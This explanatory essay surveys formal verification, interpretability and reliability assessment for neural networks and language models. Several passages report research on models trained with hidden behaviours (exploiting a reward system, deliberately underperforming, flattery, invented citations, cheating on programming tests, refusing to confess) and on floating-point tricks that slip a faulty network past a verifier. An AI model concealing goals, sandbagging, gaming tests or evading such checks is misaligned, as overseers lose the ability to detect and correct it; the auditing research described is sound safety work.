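Language models are hard to verify because of their architecture as well as their size. They are transformers, whose attention layers control how much each word's representation draws on the other words. Attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, so the calculation remains nonlinear even after a verifier has determined whether each ReLU is active. The verifier has to bound curved functions with straight lines, and these bounds become looser from layer to layer.

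The competition's transformers have only two or three layers because their designers shrank them to make verification feasible. They classify about 60% of images correctly. Verifiers must determine whether changing each pixel in an image by at most 1/255 of the brightness range could alter the classification.

Researchers have begun to prove facts about parts of larger models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves bounds for single attention layers of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, for inputs near a handful of sample texts. The largest models now in use are thousands of times larger than GPT-2.

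In principle, people could verify a whole model by chaining proofs about its layers. They would choose a set of possible inputs to each layer, then prove that every output of one layer falls within the set chosen for the next. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved bounds for individual layers of GPT-2 but could not yet link them. At one layer, the set they used was about five times too small.

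In one study, replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's prediction of the next word 21% of the time. A better verifier could not prove that synonyms leave GPT-2's predictions unchanged, because that claim is false.

Another difficulty is the number of possible inputs. GPT-2 divides text into tokens (words or pieces of words) from a list of about 50,000, so there are around 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of just ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that in the worst case, a verifier that can only query the model has to try them all. To prove anything about so many inputs, a verifier needs a compact description of them, such as a grammar, that it can reason about as a whole.

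Other researchers are trying to extend the method to more networks. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) gives tighter bounds for softmax, one of the curved functions in attention. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) splits the work across several processors to get around memory limits. Nobody can yet verify even a simple property of a large language model over a wide range of inputs.

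### Proofs that rounding breaks

Even a correct proof about a small network may not apply to the program that people run. Most verifiers treat parameters and inputs as real numbers, but computers store them as floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. Computers also round after each step, so the order of the steps can affect the result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) is 0.6. A network may perform millions of such additions, and different software performs them in different orders.

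Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point error to break a verifier's guarantees. They trained small networks to classify images and took images for which the verifier had proved that no small change would alter the answer. They adjusted each image's brightness until the verifier could only just prove this. They then used the verifier to find the permitted change that came closest to altering the answer, and added tiny random variations. They tried this on 64 images with five ways of running the networks, and in 82 of the 320 cases they found an image that the network misclassified although the verifier had ruled this out.

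The absolute-value program failed for a similar reason. The proof was about mathematical numbers, but the machine used different ones. Katz and colleagues had already acknowledged that they could not guarantee their own program's results because it used floating-point arithmetic.

Jia and Rinard reject the remedy of leaving a safety margin, such as verifying changes of up to 0.1 and promising only 0.09999, because nobody has shown that the margin is larger than the possible error. A network's designer can also make the error matter more. Jia and Rinard built a network with a unit that never quite switches on in exact arithmetic. A second verifier relied on this to prove that the network's answer could not change, but rounding switched the unit on and changed the answer. They could then scale up the outputs to make them look normal. A dishonest supplier could use this trick to get a faulty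 network past a customer's checks.

A sounder remedy is to have the verifier widen every bound enough to allow for rounding. But the result then holds only for one way of running the network, so switching to faster software or a different chip could invalidate it. Another option is to build networks that use only coarse, evenly spaced values, so that rounding errors cannot build up.

All these failures lie extremely close to the edge of what the verifier had proved, so, like the flaw in Lean's kernel, they matter most when somebody is looking for them. The 2026 competition leaves them unresolved. If a tool's counterexample works only when the organisers allow for a small numerical error, they give full marks both to that tool and to a tool that "proved" there was no counterexample.

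### When nobody can write the specification

Faster computers and better bounds may eventually overcome the problems of size and rounding, but they would not provide a specification to check the network against. Nobody can define, in terms of pixel values, which images contain a pedestrian, which is partly why people train networks to recognise them.

Researchers usually prove a property called robustness instead. They start with a photograph that a person has labelled "pedestrian" and prove that the network won't give a different label to any slightly altered version of it. Robustness matters because changes too small for people to see often make networks mislabel images. But the proof covers only images very close to that photograph, so it doesn't show that the network will recognise a different pedestrian, or the same one at dusk. A network can also be robust while giving every slightly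 altered version of a picture the same wrong label.

Some of the competition's problems come closer to what people want. In one, a network draws a picture of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The tools must prove that the estimate is accurate when the distance and four other numbers that vary the scene each stay within a small range. This is a meaningful requirement, but the proof covers only the pictures the first network can draw, so it doesn't cover fog if that network never draws fog.

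Proofs about text have a similar gap. One of the safeNLP networks detects when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. A separate model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. Researchers write or generate many paraphrases of a question, draw a box around the resulting lists, and use the tools to try to prove that the network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The proof may not cover a paraphrase that nobody thought of, because its list of numbers may fall outside the box.

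Even a substitute like this is hard to find for a general-purpose model. People can state some narrow requirements exactly, such as never printing a particular password, but "do no harm" has no agreed formal statement. Whether an answer about medicines harms anyone depends on who reads it and what they do next, so a specification would have to describe the reader and the world as well as the text. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had this difficulty in mind when they wrote that there may be no local specification of good behaviour.

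Premise 4 therefore needs to be split in two. A system can be provable without being understood, as the ACAS Xu networks were. But for the most capable models, the claim that there is no independent specification is still largely true, and proofs about their parameters cannot change that. (A proof can also draw on an explanation of how a network works, if researchers have one.)

### The dispute over guaranteed-safe AI

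Some researchers think people should write the missing specifications anyway. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that mathematical proof is the only path to controllable AGI. They expected AI to do most of the work of finding proofs. People would not have to trust that AI, because a simple program could check its proofs.

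David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a more detailed framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee may limit the probability of harm rather than rule it out.

Critics mostly object to the first two parts. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to a complete set of symbolic rules. Even if they did, he thinks it would be very hard to measure starting conditions accurately enough to prove strong guarantees about AI systems in the real world. He finds it puzzling that leading advocates have mostly dismissed limits that engineers have understood for decades.

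Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a researcher at Anthropic, makes a similar point in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says that some proposals about biology would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", because nobody knows what much of human RNA does. He broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but doesn't think it can replace work on the safety of AI itself.

Replying to Dickson in a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro agreed that moving to provably safe technology would be very challenging and might involve "great hardship and loss of life". But he argued that the past is a poor guide to what is necessary or possible, because people will soon face much more powerful adversaries and AI is becoming much better at mathematics. He also stressed that people should design systems to be provably safe instead of trying to prove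 things about whatever systems they happen to have.

This last point is a good answer to the common objection that no program can correctly decide, for every other program, whether it will ever stop. Programmers can still choose to write only programs that they can prove will stop, much as Dijkstra recommended. The point is a weaker answer to Dickson, because a system designed for verification still needs an accurate model of whatever it might harm. AI that is good at mathematics can find proofs faster, but it can't deduce the effects of an untested drug from axioms. Omohundro's reply also helps little with the opaque models that people already use. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that people would give those up, because verified software would be an uncompetitive replacement for generally capable AI.

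The two sides disagree less about narrower systems. A model of two aircraft needs little more than their positions, speeds and turning rates, and engineers can check it against real flights. The case for guaranteed safety is strongest when the relevant part of the world is this simple, but many of its supporters worry most about broad biological and social harms, where the case is weakest.

Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the main public attempt to put the idea into practice, and it has also moved towards narrower systems. Dalrymple was its first director. In late 2025 ARIA moved away from its original plans for the programme's second technical area, which was to develop the machine-learning side. Nora Ammann has since taken over as director and published a second version of the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. According to an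 update on the programme, its core mission is still to build mathematical tools for assuring AI, but the first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics, where engineers already write formal specifications.

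## Whether interpretability supplies the missing understanding

The seL4 team could ask the kernel's designers why it was safe to delete an object. Nobody can answer such a question about a newly trained network, but researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the algorithm that a network has learned. If they find the right algorithm, they should be able to build a proof on it, much as the seL4 team built one on invariants.

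### Proofs built on an explanation

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this with very small transformers. Each model takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. They trained 151 models from different random starting points, which on average got 99.92% of lists right.

"Output the largest number" is a complete specification, and there are only 64⁴ possible lists, about 16.8 million. A computer can try them all, so the researchers knew each model's exact accuracy and could see how close a proof's guarantee came to it. The models make some mistakes, so the proofs guarantee only that a model gets at least a certain percentage of lists right.

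The models turned out to use a simple method. Each has one attention layer, which takes a weighted average of information about the four numbers. Adding one to a number multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so larger numbers get much more weight. The model then copies whichever number has the most influence. The order of the numbers hardly matters. If the list is 10, 20, 30, 50, nearly all the weight goes to the 50. If it is 49, 49, 49, 50, the 50 gets only about 53% of the weight, which is normally still enough.

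Even part of this account makes a proof much shorter. Because attention averages, the model's lead for the right answer on the list 5, 17, 40, 23, for example, is a kind of average of its leads on 5, 5, 40, 23 and 17, 17, 40, 23. If it gets both of those right, whatever their order, it must get the original right too. The proof therefore only has to cover lists with no more than three different numbers, which means checking at most a few hundred thousand cases.

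Other proofs use more of the account. Since a number's weight depends almost entirely on its size, a proof can group all the numbers well below the largest and check only the worst case for the group. Wherever the account is only approximate, the proof assumes the worst possible error.

| How the proof works | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Tries every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
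| Checks lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also groups the smaller numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, but adds up the errors less carefully | 2 million | 34.9% |

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 such proof strategies and also tested the approach on 604 models for lists of other lengths. To measure how much understanding each strategy used, they counted the values it left unexplained. Trying every list leaves about a billion values unexplained, the second strategy in the table leaves about 16,000, and the strategies with the shortest proofs leave between 4,000 and 8,000. So shorter proofs generally required more understanding. Among equally long proofs, the guarantees were stronger for models that fitted the account more closely.

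Nobody has to trust the researchers' interpretation of the network in these proofs, because the calculation allows for every way the network departs from it. A mistaken interpretation weakens the guarantee but cannot make it false, just as a false invariant would have made the seL4 proof fail rather than prove something false.

This is good evidence that understanding gained after training can serve the same purpose as a designer's understanding. Lists of four numbers didn't require that understanding, since trying every list gives a better answer. But there are about 10¹⁸ lists of ten numbers, while the number of cases in the second proof grows only in proportion to the length of the list.

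### Small errors without a pattern

The main obstacle was the part of each network that the account didn't cover. Suppose a calculation contains 10,000 errors, each no larger than 0.001. If they all have the same sign, they can add up to 10. If they are random and independent, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.1. A proof has to allow for a total of 10 unless someone can show why the errors cancel.

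Gross and colleagues encountered this when they simplified several tables of parameters that the network multiplies together. Each simplification caused only a small error, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. Another strategy guaranteed 63% accuracy with a careful bound on a part of the network that barely affects the answer. With a cruder bound on the same part, it guaranteed correct answers on only about 57 of the 16.8 million lists. They suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up.

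Compact proofs can still show which explanations are incomplete. Two earlier groups had given different accounts of how small networks learn to combine two rearrangements of a set of objects. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tried to turn both accounts into proofs for networks that combine rearrangements of five objects, but neither gave a useful guarantee. They then found structure that both groups had missed. Proofs based on their account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks and ran three times as fast as trying every input.

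The new proofs guaranteed nothing for about half the networks. When the researchers looked inside these networks, they found that many did not work as the account described, so the failed proofs had exposed a gap in their understanding.

More familiar evidence had not exposed the gaps in the earlier accounts. One of the earlier groups had supported its account by altering parts of a network and watching what changed. Wu and colleagues repeated these experiments on a network that could not have worked as that group described, and the results again seemed to support the account. A successful proof is strong evidence for an explanation, but they caution that a failed one isn't strong evidence against it, because the proof may have been too pessimistic about the errors. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accordingly treats compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism,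 however researchers arrived at it.

For each of these proofs, people had to study one type of network and write a proof for it. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes how to generate proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a second network that represents a model's activity at many layers with a single list of readable features. Working with a 33-million-parameter language model that writes short stories, the researchers got meaningful bounds for single layers of one type, but not for the whole model. Errors can grow from layer to layer, as they can from tick to tick in a part-by-part copy of a machine.

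### Estimates in place of proofs

If the trouble is that proofs must assume the worst, one option is to use estimates instead. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that funded Gross and colleagues' work, wants to analyse a network's structure to estimate how often the network will do something harmful. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) argues for an alternative to testing partly because testing takes too long when the behaviour is rare.

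The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes a hypothetical catastrophe that happens only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is one in 10¹⁸. Measuring each condition separately takes about three million samples in total, while observing the catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸.

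Butler and Finelli objected to the same multiplication when engineers applied it to three versions of a program, because nobody could confirm that the versions failed independently. The center answers that independence should be derived from an analysis of the network rather than assumed. But its methods generally treat quantities as unrelated unless the analysis has found a connection. If the analysis misses one, the estimate could be badly wrong, whereas a compact proof would only give a weaker guarantee.

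The center doesn't expect people to understand the explanations behind these estimates. An explanation might be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, and written in a formal language for an algorithm to use. If this worked, it would be another counterexample to the idea that evidence about untried inputs depends on a person understanding the system.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports a method for estimating the average output of simple layered networks without running them. So far it works on networks with random parameters, which haven't learned anything. The method starts with the averages and correlations of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It could also sometimes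 estimate the probability of outputs 100 times too rare for sampling to measure, with an error under 30%.

Training creates patterns that these calculations leave out, and nobody has yet extended the method to trained networks in general. In *returning to arc*, the center's executive director describes two bets behind the research. One is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which the director thinks is very likely. The other is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which the director thinks is less than 50% likely. The director gives the center about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI that is broadly better than people makes its work obsolete.

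Even then, success would not amount to verification, because an estimated failure rate does not guarantee how the system will behave on any particular input. A general theory of deep learning might have the same limitation. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such a theory is emerging, but they expect it to accurately predict average cases, not strictly bound the worst ones. Good estimates would still be very valuable, because they could cover failure rates too low for testing to confirm. Like testing, they would depend on knowing which inputs the system will receive.

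### Reading the features of a language model

Nobody can yet fully describe a large language model's algorithm. Even its individual units are hard to interpret, because one unit may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often train a second network to stand in for part of the model, and interpret that network instead.

One common stand-in is the sparse autoencoder. At each layer, GPT-2 represents a token as a list of 768 numbers. The autoencoder converts these into a much longer list, then uses that list to approximate the original 768. It is trained to make the approximation accurate while keeping nearly every entry in the long list at zero. Each entry in the long list is called a "feature", and software labels it by summarising the texts that activate it. Another stand-in, the transcoder, reproduces the calculation that part of a layer performs.

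Anyone who reads the labels is reading about the stand-in and not about the model itself. Ladner and Althoff tested how stable these readings are in five families of language models. They replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym, or had another model rephrase the whole sentence, and checked how many of the 20 strongest features stayed the same. These are approximate averages across the layers, converted from the overlap scores they published:

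| Model | Features kept after one synonym | Features kept after a full rephrasing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 13 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

In one example, the strongest features for a sentence about cultivating a pathogen describe pathogens. Replacing one word with a synonym changes the strongest features to ones that describe workplace culture. A safety auditor who relied on the features would block the original request and allow the reworded one.

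The researchers searched for rewordings that change the features, so a typical rewording may change them less. A change in features also doesn't prove the stand-in is wrong, because the model itself may process the two sentences differently, as GPT-2 did when a synonym changed its next word. To separate these possibilities, Ladner and Althoff used a neural-network verifier to bound the difference between the stand-in and the part of the model it replaces, for every input in a small region around a sentence.

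At one of GPT-2's early layers, the researchers proved that the autoencoder typically rebuilds each of the model's numbers to within 1. That isn't very close, since rewording a sentence can change those numbers by about as much. The proven limit on the error grew in later layers. The researchers also found inputs with increasingly large actual errors there, so looser proofs don't fully explain the growth.

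Retraining the autoencoder for one layer with the verifier in mind reduced the proven bound by about 90%. Even so, the researchers could prove that only two or three of the 20 strongest features would survive every permitted change, which they attributed largely to GPT-2's own instability. Their method can check an interpretation rigorously, but the interpretation they checked was poor. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* raises the related problem that researchers usually identify a mechanism by studying single inputs, without proving that it also operates on similar ones.

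### Whether the readings help anyone predict behaviour

Understanding a program's design lets people predict what it will do in a new case. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether interpretability tools also let people predict what language models will do. The researchers first had an AI agent look for odd behaviour and run experiments to find its cause.

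For example, Google's model Gemma 3 misread a short piece of code. The call randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but the model usually answered 2 to 9. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", wrong answers fell from 26 in 30 to 1 in 30, so the names had misled the model.

The researchers then had other AI models predict the results of such experiments. Some received only the conversation, while others could also use one of three tools that describe a model's internal activity. None of the tools improved the predictions. This held for two target models and for predictors from three companies.

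The tools usually picked up both the relevant detail in the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the link between them. One tool's descriptions explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of the cases where the change mattered. Similarly, some transistors in the 6502 tracked the brightness of a pixel without helping to set it. The test was strict in that the predictors could read the model's activity but could not alter it and observe the effect, although doing so is often the best way to find a cause.

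### Blind audits of models with hidden behaviour

Bostrom and Yudkowsky hoped that engineers could inspect an AI system and verify what it was trying to do. Researchers have tested a modest version of this by training a model to have a hidden objective and asking people to find it. In a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit its reward system. In another experiment that year, auditors who could only query a set of models failed to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed.

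With so few models, it's hard to tell which methods work. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 56 versions of the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They taught some versions with example conversations and others with documents describing the behaviour, then trained all of them not to confess.

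The investigator was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses. The audit succeeded if any guess was right.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Plus many generated texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Plus many generated prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
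| Plus many generated openings that the model must use for its answers | 51.6% |
| Plus a tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't examine the model's internals. Tools that do raised the average success rate on the easiest models from 40% to 47%. On models trained more strongly against confessing, the investigator did slightly worse with these tools than with conversation alone. The honesty tool often produced false confessions, and the investigator wasted time following them up.

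Internal evidence sometimes helped. One model argued against regulating AI, but only when people asked about specific laws. The investigator discovered this in one of 16 attempts by conversation, and in eight when a sparse autoencoder showed that features related to AI governance were active. In another case, the autoencoder provided a relevant clue, features about the format of programming problems, but the investigator never worked out from it that the model was cheating on programming tests.

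Better tools may change the ranking. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes an improved honesty tool that found 83% to 91% of the hidden behaviours in the models trained on documents. The tool did about as well as the best outside tool on those models, though they are the easier ones to audit.

Audits can also report problems that don't exist. In a test from *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor read an ordinary Llama model's answers to a direct question about hidden behaviour. It correctly concluded that there was none only 8% of the time, and otherwise it usually made up a goal of keeping users engaged. Two other ways of asking raised that figure to about half. An auditor that usually reports a problem will catch many real ones, but its reports are weak evidence that a problem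 exists.

Some audits may have failed because the models lacked the behaviour the auditors were looking for. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the smaller models that Sheshadri and colleagues released alongside their main set, and only seven clearly showed the behaviour they were supposed to have. Other features of these experiments make auditing unrealistically easy. The auditors knew that there was something to find. Sheshadri and colleagues also acknowledge that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model, whereas a behaviour that emerged gradually during ordinary training might be spread more widely.

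Cryptographic results show that some planted behaviour can escape any practical inspection, even by someone who has all of a model's parameters.

### Training networks to be readable

Developers can also try to train networks that are easier to interpret. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained small language models with nearly all of their connections fixed at zero. In an ordinary network, a unit may receive signals from thousands of others, each of which matters a little. If a unit receives signals from only a handful of others, a person may be able to trace the whole circuit behind a simple behaviour.

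This could also help with proofs. A connection whose strength is exactly zero contributes no error, so a proof would have fewer small, patternless terms to allow for. People who read such a circuit are reading the network itself, so they don't need to check whether a stand-in represents it faithfully.

Size is the main difficulty. Ladner and Althoff note that methods for tracing circuits in the real model don't yet work on the most capable language models. Understanding a sparse model also doesn't explain an ordinary one that gives similar answers, because the two may work differently. So developers would have to use the sparse model in place of the ordinary one and accept any loss of speed or ability.

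The crosscoder researchers found a milder form of this trade-off when they made their description of a model sparser. With a moderate penalty on overlapping features, the strongest feature at each unit alone achieved 63% of the full description's performance, compared with 10% without the penalty. A much stronger penalty reduced the full description's accuracy by about half in the layer they examined.

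### The case for relying on interpretability, and the case against

The survey by Barez and colleagues examines whether understanding how models work makes them safer. Its case for interpretability starts from the limits of testing. A model might behave well only because it detects that it is being tested, and the usual safety measures could miss this because they look at behaviour. Evidence about what the model is computing might help where more tests of the same kind wouldn't.

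A second argument is that unless people can explain why a network succeeds, they can't tell which changes in its surroundings will make it fail. For example, someone who knows that Gemma relies on the names in a piece of code can predict that it will have trouble when those names are misleading, which they couldn't predict from a high score on a programming test.

The survey also lists risks, including false confidence from a partial or mistaken understanding, failures once a model is in use, deliberate exploitation by people who know what the auditors look for, and the possibility that money and researchers might do more good elsewhere. The risk of false confidence looks serious given the evidence. The earlier accounts of small networks that Wu and colleagues examined were plausible and supported by experiments, yet they left out much of the mechanism, even though those networks have a single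 hidden layer and a task with a complete mathematical description. A partial account of a large language model is harder to check and easier to mistake for a complete one.

Supporters can reply that understanding doesn't need to be complete to be useful. This is true when people are looking for faults. If an unexpected feature leads an auditor to a bad behaviour, the auditor can confirm the behaviour by getting the model to repeat it, whether or not the feature's label was accurate. The reply is much weaker when people want to show that a fault is absent. The seL4 proof needed invariants that held across the whole kernel, and an account of most of a language model's activity doesn't limit what the rest can do. Compact proofs do quantify what an incomplete account can guarantee, but for whole language models the guarantee is still effectively zero.

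## Whether knowing the design beforehand restores confidence

Suppose a hospital technician has two memory sticks, each holding a program for the same model of infusion pump, a machine that delivers drugs into a vein. One came from the manufacturer with a specification, design documents and test reports. The other turned up in a drawer without a label. The technician compares the programs and finds them identical, byte for byte.

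On the same pump, with the same inputs, the programs will do the same things and make the same mistakes. The manufacturer's documents give the technician reasons to trust its copy, but they can't make that copy any safer. Now that the technician has compared the files, those reasons apply equally to the copy from the drawer.

According to the argument about opaque systems, people who knew how a system would work before they built it have grounds for trusting it that nobody else has. The memory sticks show that these grounds lie in the system's provenance, the record of who made it, from what design and by what process, rather than in the system itself. A technician with only the unlabelled stick would be worse off, but other evidence might make up for the missing record.

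### Proof and testimony

A machine-checked proof that the program never exceeds the set dose would apply equally to both copies. Anyone can run the proof checker without knowing who wrote the program or the proof. The manufacturer's statement that careful engineers built the program from a sound design is testimony, so its value depends on the manufacturer's honesty and competence. It also applies to this file only if nobody has altered or swapped it since. If the documents were forged, the technician would lose any reason to trust the program that came from them, but a proof would still hold.

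Documents do make a proof easier to find. With only the unlabelled stick, the technician could still write a specification, because hospital staff know what a pump must never do. But someone would have to work out the program's invariants from the code, without the help that seL4's designers gave its verifiers.

Documents also help with any part of a program that serves no stated requirement. Bloomfield and Rushby say that assurance includes showing that such parts have no unacceptable effects, a task called "innocuity". For example, a program may need only a few trigonometric functions but include a whole library. A designer can point out which parts are unneeded, but someone who has only the file may be unable to tell them from safety features that rarely run.

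Knowing the design saves work in all these ways, but the finished proof doesn't depend on it. People with enough time or good enough tools could produce the proof without the design documents.

### What a design argument adds to testing

Few programs have a complete proof, so assessors usually combine testing with evidence about how people designed and checked the program. Aviation's DO-178C guidelines, for example, set 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for the lowest of the four levels that have objectives. Meeting them mostly involves checking requirements, specifications and code against each other, which doesn't measure how often the program fails. Assessors don't expect to find faults at this stage, because a fault would cast serious doubt on the development process.

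Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, offer an explanation of what this work achieves. On their account, meeting more objectives makes assessors more confident of one fixed claim, that the program has no fault that could cause a serious failure. Let p be the probability of this claim before any testing. If the program does have a fault, let q be the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen trial. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is then

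p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first does not. If p is 0.9, the program has at least a 90% chance of never failing, however long people use it.

Testing alone can't support a claim like that. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) consider a system that will face 10,000 demands in its lifetime. To be 90% sure that it will survive them all, assessors could show that it fails on average at most once in 100,000 demands, which by the 3/λ rule would take about 300,000 failure-free trials. Or they could show that it has a 90% chance of having no faults.

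A 10% chance of a fault would still worry people if the fault could cause frequent failures, so testing remains important. Suppose the program has passed 1,000 trials. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it fails the next one is

(1 − p)(1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰q / [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰]

Nobody knows q, the chance that a faulty program fails a trial, but assessors can calculate the worst case. If 1,000 of 2,000 programs are perfect and the rest are faulty, p is 0.5. If the faulty ones fail 10% of the time, practically none of them will pass 1,000 trials, so any program that passes is almost certainly perfect. If they fail once in a million trials, nearly all of them will pass, but they're very unlikely to fail the next trial. The worst value of q is between these two, at about 0.00128. About 278 of the 1,000 faulty programs then pass, and they make up 22% of all the programs that pass. Multiplying 22% by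 0.00128 gives a 0.00028 chance that a program that has passed will fail the next trial.

| Chance that the program had no fault before testing (p) | Worst-case chance of failing the next trial after 1,000 successes |
|---|---|
| 0 | no useful limit |
| 0.01 | 2.6 × 10⁻³ (1 in 380) |
| 0.1 | 1.1 × 10⁻³ (1 in 910) |
| 0.5 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ (1 in 3,600) |
| 0.9 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ (1 in 25,000) |
| 0.99 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ (1 in 270,000) |

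Faulty programs needn't all fail equally often, but Strigini and Povyakalo proved that assuming they do gives the most pessimistic forecast. When p is 0, there is no useful limit because the assessor has ruled out the only explanation that guarantees success. Someone who was certain that the program fails half the time would have to go on believing it after 1,000 successes. (The ordinary statistical result still applies: a program that failed more than three times in 1,000 would probably not have passed.)

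Forecasts for longer periods also improve. By Littlewood and Strigini's argument, a system that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of surviving another year, given no other information. The chance is at least 83% if p was 0.5 and at least 97% if p was 0.9.

Guesses that seem cautious can be dangerous. An assessor might assume that a faulty program is equally likely to have any failure rate from 0 to 100%, which means it fails half the time on average. Nearly all such programs would fail early, so 1,000 successes would make the assessor far too confident. With p at 0.5, the assessor would put the chance of failing the next trial at about one in a million, 280 times lower than the worst case.

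A single failure invalidates the whole argument, because it proves that the program has a fault. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this an advantage. When a product fails that people thought was practically immune to design faults, they normally withdraw it until they find out why.

A successful type of aircraft may make 100 million to one billion flights, but according to Rushby and colleagues, its maker may complete only about 1,000 test flights before certification. At first, though, regulators need confidence only in the first few months of service, when few of the aircraft are flying, and those months provide evidence for the next few. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that if assessors are 95% confident that the software has no faults, then after n hours without a failure, another 10n failure-free hours are likely. The earliest passengers face the most uncertainty, but Bloomfield and Rushby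 consider this ethical because the estimated risk is acceptable at every stage.

### Where the probability could come from

The calculation is only as accurate as the value of p. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two sources for this value. The organisation may have used the same process to make a series of similar products that proved to be free of faults. Or its checks may be known to catch a high percentage of faults, and combining that percentage with an estimate of the initial number of faults gives the chance that none are left. Both sources are imperfect. Nobody can be sure that the earlier products had no faults, or that the new one is similar enough to them, and the data are scarce.

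Knowing the design gives more confidence when the design is simple. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, discuss the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, which has two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that it had no faults, so the requirement was only that it fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so a claim that its design is free of faults might be credible.

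Butler and Finelli objected to multiplying the failure rates of two programs, because the same difficult situation may make both fail. Littlewood and Rushby instead multiply the chance that the main system fails by the chance that the backup has a fault at all. They can do this because a difficult situation can't put a fault in a program that has none. If the chances are one in 1,000 and one in 100, the product is one in 100,000. They add another one in 100,000 for mistakes that could affect both systems, such as a wrong requirement, so the overall chance of failing on a demand is about one in 50,000. They admit that nobody has experience of estimating the chance that a system has a fault.

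An opaque system has no design argument to support it, but other evidence could raise p. Someone may be able to prove a property directly, as Katz and colleagues did for the aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Confidence in that property then depends on the verifier and the proof's assumptions, not on how the network was made.

The other kind of evidence is a good track record for the process that made the system. Strigini and Povyakalo don't require anyone to understand why a process has worked, so a training procedure could in principle have such a record. So far, the records of training procedures suggest low failure rates at best, not perfection. The small networks that Gross and colleagues trained got about eight answers in 10,000 wrong on average, which is a reason to expect a similar error rate from the next network trained the same way.

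Strigini and Povyakalo allow for products that are almost free of faults, but over a long period the difference between these and perfect products is large. A program with a 90% chance of being perfect has at least a 90% chance of surviving a million demands. If there is instead a 90% chance that its failure rate is only one in a million demands, the guaranteed chance of surviving a million demands falls to about 33%. For ten million demands, it falls to about one in 25,000.

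For a brain emulation, the chance of perfection, p, depends on the requirement. If the requirement is to always make the right decision, p is zero even for a flawless copy, because no human brain does that. For a narrower requirement, such as never sending signals outside a certain range to a robot's motors, p could be high, but the evidence would probably come from a proof about the software.

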